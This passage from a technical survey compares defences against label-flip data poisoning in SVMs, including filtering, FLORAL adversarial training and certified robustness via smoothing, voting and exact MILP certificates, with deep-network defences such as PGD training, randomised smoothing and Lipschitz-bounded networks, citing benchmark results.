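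The unhinged loss is convex, but Long and Servedio's negative result does not apply to it because it has no lower limit. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that a strong 2-norm penalty makes other convex losses approach the same solution, which may explain why low values of C helped in the tests of Demontis and colleagues. The guarantee for the unhinged loss covers only random flips that are equally likely for both labels. The classifier may be inaccurate even on clean data, as it may be with a very strong penalty.

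### Filtering and relabelling

A designer can also clean the labels before training. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a defence that relabels training points according to their nearest neighbours. This method resembles the first vote of the infinity-norm SVM and has the same weakness against clusters of flipped labels.

Other defences remove outliers. *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes two basic filters, one that discards points outside a sphere and another that discards points outside a slab. A point with a flipped label often looks like an outlier because it lies near the centre of the class opposite its label. Filters also limit how extreme a poisoned point can be, and Suya and colleagues' bound suggests why this helps.

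In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated approximate upper bounds on the damage any attack can do after filtering. The bounds assume that the training and test data have similar distributions and that the filter removes little genuine data. On the MNIST digits 1 and 7 with 30% poisoned data, the upper bound on the test error was 7% for a filter set without the poisoned data. When the filter was set using the poisoned data, which let the attacker influence it, an attack raised the error to 40%.

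The spam example shows how this can happen. The correctly labelled legitimate messages have their centre at x = −1, so a flipped message at x = 5 is 6 away from it. Four flips move the centre to 0.7. The flipped messages are then only 4.3 away from the centre, and the correctly labelled ones are 1.7 away from it.

Attackers can also design poisoned points to pass a filter. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) found that a small share of such points is often enough to defeat the filter. According to the survey, one method places poisoned points close together so that they do not look unusual. *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks* notes that this is easier when the data have many features. All these attackers choose the features of their points, which an attacker who can only flip labels cannot do.

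Trusted data make filtering easier, but they may be expensive or impossible to collect. Koh and colleagues point out that a defender with enough trusted data could train on those alone. An attacker who corrupts the trusted set can also do particular harm.

### Adversarial training on labels

Adversarial training can simulate label flips just as it simulates changes to inputs. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) presents FLORAL, a method for kernel SVMs. In each round, a simulated attacker flips the labels of k training points chosen at random from the 2k with the largest sample coefficients. The algorithm then takes one gradient step on the SVM's dual problem with these labels and moves the coefficients back to values that satisfy the constraints.

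Bal and colleagues chose this attacker over one that maximises the hinge loss, because points with a very large loss are easy to recognise and may not do the most damage. The choice may also help to clean the data, because a label that was wrong before training tends to have a large coefficient, so the simulated attacker may flip it back. On Moon, an artificial data set with two crescent-shaped classes, FLORAL reversed 25% to 35% of the flipped labels.

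The paper proves that training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and takes small steps, but the conditions are restrictive. The proof assumes that no coefficients tie, but an SVM often gives many points the same coefficient, C. It also requires a constant to be below 1. With an RBF kernel, the constant is below 1 only if each training point's similarities to all the others sum to less than 1, which fails whenever the data contain dense clusters.

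The table compares the test accuracy of FLORAL with that of several defences above, measured at the end of training and averaged over five runs. In the Moon tests, the attacker flipped the labels of either the points farthest from a linear boundary or those chosen by the tilting attack. In the tests on the MNIST digits 1 and 7, the attacker flipped the labels of random points among those with the largest coefficients.

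| Training method | Moon, no flips | Moon, 25% farthest | Moon, 10% tilting | Moon, 25% tilting | MNIST, 10% | MNIST, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 96.8% | 71.7% | 88.6% | 72.2% | 92.0% | 74.1% |
| Kernel-matrix correction | 94.0% | 69.3% | 93.0% | 72.3% | 94.0% | 71.2% |
| Filtering by clusters | 94.1% | 69.7% | 90.2% | 75.9% | 97.4% | 82.2% |
| Relabelling by neighbours | 88.1% | 72.1% | 89.6% | 79.1% | 97.7% | 79.5% |
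| FLORAL | 96.6% | 76.8% | 92.8% | 82.4% | 97.8% | 83.0% |

FLORAL did best in all but two columns, where it was within 0.2 percentage points of the best method. The kernel correction helped when 10% of labels were flipped but was no better than an ordinary SVM at 25%, even though Bal and colleagues set μ to the true share of flipped labels. The comparison did not include the least-squares or infinity-norm SVM.

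FLORAL had some advantages in these tests. Bal and colleagues tried several values of k and reported the one that performed best, and the MNIST attack followed the same rule as FLORAL's simulated attacker. The tilting attack is a fairer test because FLORAL did not train against it, but no attacker adapted to FLORAL itself.

Bal and colleagues also classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They took 768 features per review from RoBERTa, a language model they had trained further on this task, and used 20,000 reviews to train the SVMs. With 40% of the labels flipped, FLORAL was 86.4% accurate and RoBERTa itself 77.2%. But an ordinary SVM on the same features was 85.8% accurate, so adversarial training accounted for only a small part of the difference. The researchers seem to have used clean data to train the RoBERTa model that produced the features, so the features may have carried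 information about the correct labels.

### Certificates from random flips

None of these training methods guarantees that a particular prediction is safe from flipped labels. A certificate against label flips guarantees that the prediction would have been the same if up to r training labels had been different. If an attacker flipped at most r labels, the classifier gives the same answer it would have given without the attack, although that answer may still be wrong.

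Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain such certificates by adding flips of their own. Imagine flipping each training label with probability q, training a classifier, and repeating this many times. The final prediction is the majority vote of all these classifiers. If an attacker changes r labels, the random flips partly hide the change. A measure of the remaining difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q). If the winning label has a share p of the vote, the prediction cannot change as long as

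r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q)))

A 99% share of the vote certifies a prediction against four adversarial label flips when q = 0.3, but against none when q = 0.1. At q = 0.1, even a 99.9999% share certifies against only three. More random flips hide the attack better but make the classifiers less accurate and the vote less decisive.

Training thousands of classifiers would be slow, and sampling could not confirm a share extremely close to 100%. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid both problems by using least squares. The score of a new input is then a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Flipping labels at random makes the score a sum of independent random terms, and the Chernoff inequality gives an upper bound on the probability that this sum falls on the wrong side. The certificate therefore needs no sampling and is certain to hold.

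The same property gives an exact certificate for a plain least-squares SVM with a fixed C. Each flip changes the score by an amount that does not depend on the other labels, so the attacker does best by making the most harmful flips first. In the spam example, with almost no penalty on the weights, a message at x = 1 has a score of 0.226 before the attack. Each flip at x = 5 lowers the score by 0.097, which confirms that the attacker needs three flips.

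Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their method on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. An attacker could change more than 99% of an undefended classifier's test predictions with at most 23 label flips per prediction. With q = 0.0001, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of the test images. By the formula, certifying a prediction against 23 flips at this q requires the losing label's share of the vote to be below about 10⁻¹⁸⁴, so the calculation needed high-precision arithmetic.

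The certificates assume that the attacker changes only the labels, and that the features were not learned from the attacked labels. For Dogfish, the features came from a network trained on other kinds of images. The method can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. On the MNIST digits 1 and 7, the smoothed classifier was 94.5% accurate, compared with 99.1% for an undefended one. When Bal and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels on these digits, the most accurate smoothed classifier they tried reached 86.8%, compared with 97.8% for FLORAL, which has no certificate.

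### Certificates from voting

Voting can certify predictions against flipped labels much as it does against changed features. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the training set into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. A flipped label affects only one part and therefore at most one vote. The assignment to parts must not depend on the labels, or a single flip could affect several votes.

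On CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes, this method certified 50% of test images against 392 label flips, using 1,000 parts. Smoothing certified 50% against 175 flips. The two experiments used different features and models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of voting.

Splitting works poorly when labels are scarce. When Gosch and colleagues divided the labels of a network of scientific papers into 80 parts, accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 79% for one classifier trained on all the labels. They reduce this loss by having each classifier guess extra labels from its own part before the final training. A flipped label can cause wrong guesses within its part, but it still changes at most one vote.

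### Exact certificates for kernel SVMs

Smoothing and voting certify special classifiers, and may underestimate how many flipped labels those classifiers can withstand. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact test for a kernel SVM without an offset. In this version of the attacker's two-level problem, the attacker tries to make the SVM give one particular input the wrong score.

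Because training is convex, Sabanayagam and colleagues can replace the inner problem with the conditions that hold exactly at its optimum. These conditions are nonlinear because they multiply labels by sample coefficients. But a label is either +1 or −1 and a coefficient lies between 0 and C, so a new variable and a few linear constraints can represent each product exactly. Additional yes-or-no variables indicate whether each coefficient is 0, C or in between. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the worst score found by solving it has the original sign, no allowed set of flips changes the prediction.

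The program has three yes-or-no variables for each training label, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Gosch and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 40 labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues used kernels that correspond to infinitely wide neural networks on a two-class version of the paper network with 20 labels. The smallest attack they tested was one flip. The best kernel, which used links between papers, gave predictions that were both correct and certified against one flip for 79.1% of the test papers, compared with 22.7% for a kernel that ignored the links.

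There are only 6,196 ways to flip at most four of 20 labels, so retraining a small SVM for each is practical, although Sabanayagam and colleagues describe checking every combination as infeasible beyond one or two flips. The number of combinations rises to about 100 million with 40 labels and up to eight flips.

Certifying each prediction separately assumes that the attacker can choose different flips for every test input, but in reality one set of flips usually has to work against the whole test set. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also give a collective certificate, which finds the largest number of predictions that a single set of flips can change. On the paper network with a budget of four flips, they could certify no individual prediction for any of the kernels that used links. With the collective certificate, they showed that more than 40% of predictions survive any single attack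 on the kernels they compared, although which ones survive may depend on the flips.

An exact certificate measures an SVM's robustness but does not improve it. It could still provide a cleaner test of balanced influence than the experiments so far, because it does not rely on a heuristic attack. The kernel correction changes only some of the numbers in the training conditions, so the same kind of program could compute how many flips the ordinary and corrected SVMs withstand on the same small data set.

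## How these methods compare with deep-network defences

A deep network computes its scores in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network therefore has no formula for the worst change to an input, and its loss is not convex in the weights, so training may stop far from the best solution. Designers either search for harmful changes during training, though the search may miss the worst one, or build the classifier so that they can prove a limit on the damage.

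### Adversarial training with an approximate search

Adversarial training of a network usually relies on projected gradient descent (PGD). For each batch of training inputs, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from the original input or from a random point within the attack budget.
2. Move the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the input is now outside the budget, move it back to the nearest point inside.
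4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the changed input.

The search can fail even on a tiny network. Take one input feature, one ReLU unit and the score

f(x) = 1 − 4 max(0, x − 0.5)

An input at x = 0 with the label +1 has a score of 1 and a hinge loss of 0. An attacker with a budget of 1 can move it to x = 1, where the score is −1 and the loss is 2. But the score is flat around 0, so a search that starts there never moves and finds a loss of 0. A random start between −1 and 1 lands on the slope only one time in four.

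For a linear classifier, the term ε‖w‖∗ gives the worst-case loss exactly. Adversarial training of a network relies on a search for damaging perturbations, which can't find a loss above the worst case. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that this training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The training provides no certificate, so testers have to measure robustness with known attacks. Many defences that did well in such tests later failed against stronger attacks.

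The standard test for image classifiers is AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, the newest from 2024. On CIFAR-10, the best model was 93.6% accurate on clean images and 75.3% accurate when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best model was 78.8% accurate on clean images and 62.1% accurate under attack, with a limit of 4/255.

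Making a network more robust lowers its accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared 41 of the 98 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, and all 30 ImageNet models, with networks of the same design that had ordinary training. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides certificates without analysing the network. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the majority vote. A small change to the input hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. Rosenfeld and colleagues' label-flip certificates use the same idea, with random label flips instead of noise.

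Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the winning label of two gets a share p of the vote. No change with a 2-norm below

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a normal variable falls with probability p. In the one-unit example, the score is positive for x below 0.75. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of x = 0 stays below 0.75 with a probability of 93.3%, because 0.75 is 1.5 standard deviations away. The certified distance is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. It is exact here because the boundary is a single point. With a curved boundary the certificate is usually smaller than the true distance.

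In practice, one has to estimate p from a sample. If 933 of 1,000 noisy copies get the label +1, one can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least about 90%, and the certified distance falls to about 0.65. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and each prediction requires running the network many times.

Sampling also limits the distance that can be certified. With σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies only a distance of 0.95 at this level of confidence. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a matching pattern on MNIST. At the same σ, plain smoothing certified 69.0% of test images at a distance of 0.75 and a training method called SmoothMix certified 96.9%, but no method certified any image at a distance of 1. More noise allows larger certified distances but makes the images harder to classify.

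A designer can reduce that problem by removing the noise before classification. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes the usual setup for ImageNet, in which a diffusion model cleans each noisy copy and a pretrained classifier then labels it. Diffusion models are image generators that work by removing noise. The classifier was 88.6% accurate on clean images and had no defence of its own. Carlini and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 and certified 71% of ImageNet test images against changes with a 2-norm of 0.5.

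### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A Lipschitz constant L limits how much a network can magnify a change to its input. A change of size ε moves the list of class scores by at most Lε. For 2-norm attacks, this can reduce the winning score's lead over any other by at most √2 Lε, so the prediction cannot change while

ε < (lead of the winning score) / (√2 L)

For a linear classifier with a single score, the Lipschitz constant L is ‖w‖₂ and the certificate is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate for kernel machines uses the largest slope near each input, whereas L bounds the slope everywhere. In the one-unit example, L is 4 and the certified distance at x = 0 is 0.25, a third of the true distance, because the steep part of the score determines L even though the input lies on the flat part.

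Computing the smallest valid L for a trained network is difficult. Multiplying together the largest magnification of each layer gives a valid L, but it can be far larger than the smallest one. Suppose one layer doubles the first feature and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. The product is 2 × 2 = 4, although the two layers together leave every input unchanged.

Designers avoid this waste by using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. Stacking these layers therefore adds no magnification, and the usual nonlinear functions never magnify, so the whole network has L = 1. Such a network certifies a prediction against changes of 36/255, a common test distance, whenever the winning score leads by at least 0.20. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network and no sampling.

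Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to take so much computation that most networks of this kind had at most 32 million weights. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, replaced the usual gradient step with a small rotation of each matrix. This keeps the matrix orthogonal apart from rounding errors, which they correct after each pass through the data. They trained networks with up to 2 billion weights. On ImageNet, the largest took 17.8 minutes per pass on a machine with eight H100 GPUs.

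These certificates cover 2-norm changes. For infinity-norm changes, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists results from several methods based on interval arithmetic, which Ranzato and Zanella applied to kernel SVMs. These methods carry a range of possible values through each layer and train the network on the worst combination. The next table combines that paper's figures with those of Bunzel and Hu and colleagues. "Tested" means accuracy under AutoAttack, and "certified" means the share of images that are labelled correctly and have a proof that no allowed change alters the label.

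| Data | Limit on the change | Evidence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Infinity-norm, 8/255 | Tested | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Infinity-norm, 8/255 | Certified | 52.0% | 35.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Infinity-norm, 2/255 | Certified | 79.8% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2-norm, 0.5 | Tested | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2-norm, 108/255 (0.42) | Certified | 92.7% | 55.8% |
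| CIFAR-10 | 2-norm, 36/255 (0.14) | Certified | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | Infinity-norm, 4/255 | Tested | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | 2-norm, 1 | Certified | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 2-norm, 36/255 (0.14) | Certified | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The 81.7% certified accuracy and 75.3% tested accuracy on CIFAR-10 are not directly comparable, because the certified result covers much smaller changes to the image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each by the tested limit of 8/255 produces a 2-norm of 1.74, about twelve times the certified limit of 36/255. At similar limits, tested accuracy is 30 to 40 points higher than certified accuracy. Part of this gap comes from loose proofs and the restrictions that certified training puts on a network, and part may come from attacks that nobody has found yet.

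One could also try to certify an ordinary trained network exactly. For ReLU networks this problem is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues note, and the time required can grow exponentially with the network's size. The same check on a linear classifier takes one division. But a classifier that is easy to certify can still have small certificates. Brau and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier with small margins, which is certifiable but not robust.

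### Kernel machines against networks

Ribeiro and colleagues note that finding the worst input change is generally intractable for kernel machines too. In November 2026, Yadav and colleagues published a broad test of whether kernel machines are nevertheless more robust in practice.

The experiments compared SVMs, kernel ridge regression and kernel logistic regression, all with Gaussian and Laplacian kernels, against neural networks. The main data sets were FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST (an extended version of the MNIST digits). The networks were LeNet-5 (a small image network from the 1990s), fully connected networks with two to five layers, and a much larger WideResNet. The comparison also included adversarially trained versions of LeNet and a fully connected network. All models were attacked with 100 steps of PGD and with one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and the reported accuracy is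 the lower of the two results.

The table gives accuracy under infinity-norm attacks for models that had no adversarial training.

| Classifier | FashionMNIST, no attack | FashionMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, no attack | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 90.5% | 26.9% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 57.6% |
| WideResNet | 93.6% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 30.7% |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6% | 50.7% | 93.1% | 83.0% | 49.5% |
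| Laplacian SVM | 90.0% | 69.1% | 90.5% | 82.9% | 60.4% |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3% | 66.3% | 92.6% | 86.7% | 69.5% |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2% | 73.0% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 62.6% |

On FashionMNIST, the kernel machines were far more robust than LeNet, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. On KMNIST, both networks beat every kernel machine in the table at a budget of 8/255, and the Laplacian kernels overtook the networks only under stronger attacks.

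Logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at 40/255 without any adversarial training, while the adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0% and the adversarially trained fully connected network 20.1%. The kernel classifier took about 30 seconds to train, compared with 12 to 15 minutes for the networks.

Yadav and colleagues also estimated the smallest change to each test image that would make a model misclassify it. For the median KMNIST image, this change was nearly twice as large for kernel logistic regression as for the adversarially trained networks. The estimates come from the same kind of attack, however, so they would be too high if the attack worked badly on kernel machines.

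### Reasons for doubt

The networks were at a disadvantage at 40/255 because they had been trained on KMNIST against attacks of only 16/255. Networks trained for larger changes can do much better on simple images. Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST experiment used a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% for changes of 0.4, or 102/255. On the similar QMNIST digits, Laplacian kernel ridge regression kept 61.8% accuracy at 32/255, less than a third of that size. Yadav and colleagues also adversarially trained only small networks, and their comparison did not include an adversarially trained WideResNet.

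Kernel logistic regression was among the least accurate models without an attack. On FashionMNIST, the Gaussian version scored 87.0%, compared with 90.5% for LeNet, so some of its robustness may come from a trade-off with clean accuracy.

With a Gaussian kernel, the choice of loss had a large effect. At 40/255 on KMNIST, the classifier with logistic loss kept 73.4%, while kernel ridge regression kept 12.5% and the SVM kept 16.2% according to the main text, or 3.9% according to a table in the appendix. With a Laplacian kernel, the logistic and hinge losses gave almost equal results at this budget, 12.5% and 11.4%, so the logistic loss alone does not explain the gap.

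Different kernel widths might explain the results. Yadav and colleagues chose each model's settings for the best clean accuracy, and searched different ranges for different losses. They also trained logistic regression by gradient steps, and stopping such training early can have the same effect as a strong penalty on the weights.

Another possible explanation is that the attack failed. The hyperparameter search for logistic regression included a kernel length scale of 0.5. With this narrow kernel, two images that differ by 0.25 in a typical pixel have a similarity of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which is close to the smallest positive number that single-precision arithmetic can represent. The computed gradient could then be zero or badly rounded, and PGD would have no reliable direction to follow.

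The SPSA check that exposed misleading gradients in random-feature classifiers covers Gaussian logistic regression on FashionMNIST and QMNIST, but not on KMNIST. SPSA was also weak at large budgets, so a model can look robust under it when it is not. On KMNIST at a budget of 40/255, SPSA left the Gaussian SVM with 58.9% accuracy, while PGD reduced it to 3.9%.

The parts of AutoAttack that the study left out would have made a better check. One of them, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random squares of pixels by the full budget and keeps the changes that raise the loss, so flat regions of the loss hinder it less. Another test that needs little computation would be to check whether the altered images that fool the Gaussian SVM also fool logistic regression.

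### Harder images and tabular data

The advantage of kernel machines shrinks on colour photographs. Yadav and colleagues tested five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as deer versus truck. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four pairs, but by at most 4 percentage points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines under 2-norm attacks and more robust under infinity-norm attacks.

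On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, a Gaussian kernel machine was 62.6% accurate without an attack. Yadav and colleagues raised the accuracy to 82.5% by turning the machine into a recursive feature machine, which repeatedly rescales its inputs to emphasise the directions in which its score changes most. Under an attack at 8/255, however, the recursive feature machine was less accurate than the original, at 21.3% against 34.4%. Emphasising the most informative directions also makes the score more sensitive to changes along them, as a large feature weight does in a linear classifier.

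Results on tabular data were mixed. The attack changes a row and then adjusts it to satisfy rules found in the data, such as which combinations of values can occur. At a budget of 0.03, kernel ridge regression kept 85.6% on bank marketing data and a fully connected network kept 80.8%. On the Adult census data, the network kept 61.3% and kernel ridge regression 45.4%. These percentages count only the altered rows that satisfied the rules, so they cover different rows for different models.

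Earlier studies were less favourable to kernel machines. Biggio and colleagues evaded SVMs with gradient attacks in their PDF experiment, and Yadav and colleagues cite a 2021 thesis by Wang that found linear and Gaussian SVMs not robust. Yadav and colleagues' own Gaussian SVM also fell to 8.3% accuracy on FashionMNIST at 20/255. Han and Rubinstein's ratio attack defeated narrow kernels that had resisted ordinary gradient descent. The new results are good evidence that many kernel machines lose accuracy more slowly than small undefended networks on simple images. The claim that kernel machines match adversarially trained networks depends mostly on Gaussian logistic regression, the model with the least complete attack tests.

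### Convex training of shallow networks

Part of the linear theory still applies to some networks. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each unit is active on some training points and inactive on the others. If this pattern is fixed, the unit's output on the training points is linear in its weights. Pilanci and Ergen (2020) used this to replace ordinary training with a convex problem that has a separate set of weights for every possible pattern and constraints that keep each set consistent with its pattern. If the network is wide enough, the best solution to the convex problem corresponds to the best network.

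*Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (Bai, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) extends this problem to adversarial training. It requires each pattern to stay the same for every allowed change to the training inputs. The score is then linear over those changes, and the worst-case hinge loss again contains a dual norm. The requirement excludes some networks, so the convex problem gives an upper bound on the lowest worst-case loss, whereas PGD training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

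The number of patterns limits the method. For 1,000 training points in general position, each with ten features, there are about 5 × 10²¹ patterns. A practical solver has to use a random sample of them, so it is no longer certain to find the best network.

### Networks that are convex in their input

Pfrommer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, make the classifier's score a convex function of the input, or of features computed from it with a known Lipschitz constant. Using ReLU units and allowing only nonnegative weights between hidden layers can ensure this convexity. Training remains nonconvex in the weights, but certification becomes easy.

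A convex function never falls below its tangent. If the score g(x) is positive, a change δ therefore leaves it at or above

g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ ≥ g(x) − ‖∇g(x)‖∗ ‖δ‖

and the prediction cannot change for any δ smaller than g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖∗. This is the linear certificate with the gradient in place of w, and it holds for any norm. For example, g(x) = x² − 1 has a score of 8 and a slope of 6 at x = 3, so the certified distance is 1.33. The true distance to the boundary at x = 1 is 2.

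The certificate covers only inputs with positive scores. At x = 0 the score is −1 and the slope is zero, yet a change of 1 in x reaches the boundary. This limitation is acceptable in spam and malware detection if attackers disguise only malicious inputs, because the designer can assign positive scores to the malicious class. Russu and colleagues' unequal error costs reflect the same asymmetry.

### Linear classifiers on frozen features

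Designers often fit a linear classifier to the features that an existing network computes, as with probes on language models. The certificates for such a classifier cover bounded changes to the features, but an attacker changes the input and can use the gradient through the entire network to choose those changes.

If the frozen network has a Lipschitz constant L, an input change of size ε can move the features by up to Lε and the score by up to Lε‖w‖₂. Suppose the network outputs four features, all equal to 1, to the classifier with four weights of 1.5. The score is 6 and ‖w‖₂ is 3, so the features lie 6/3 = 2 from the boundary. If L is 1, the prediction is safe against any input change with a 2-norm below 2. If the best available value of L is 100, the guarantee covers only changes below 0.02.

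A designer can get a more useful guarantee by choosing a frozen network with a small known L, or by applying randomised smoothing to the complete system. Smoothing needs only the final predictions, so it can certify them against changes to the original input regardless of what happens inside the network.

### Comparison by use

The final column below uses different data sets, so its figures show typical costs and do not rank the methods.

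| Method | Data | Attack | Guarantee | Cost | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier with limited weights | Words, keywords, app features | Changes to a few features | Exact if the attacker can make any change within the norm limit | Convex training, one division per certificate | Sec-SVM detected 75.4% of malware, an ordinary SVM 77.3% |
| Kernel machine with ordinary training | Small grey-scale images | Infinity-norm or 2-norm | None from training; separate certificates are loose | About 30 seconds of training on FashionMNIST | 87% to 90% on FashionMNIST |
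| Adversarially trained network | Photographs | Usually infinity-norm | None | Several gradient steps per training input | 93.6% on CIFAR-10, 78.8% on ImageNet |
| Interval-trained network | Small photographs | Infinity-norm | Certain but conservative | Ranges of values through every layer | 52.0% on CIFAR-10 when trained for 8/255 |
| Randomised smoothing | Photographs | 2-norm | Holds with high probability | Many network runs per prediction | Usually below that of the underlying classifier |
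| Lipschitz-bounded network | Photographs | 2-norm | Certain but conservative | One network run per certificate, large networks to train | 92.7% on CIFAR-10, 57.0% on ImageNet |
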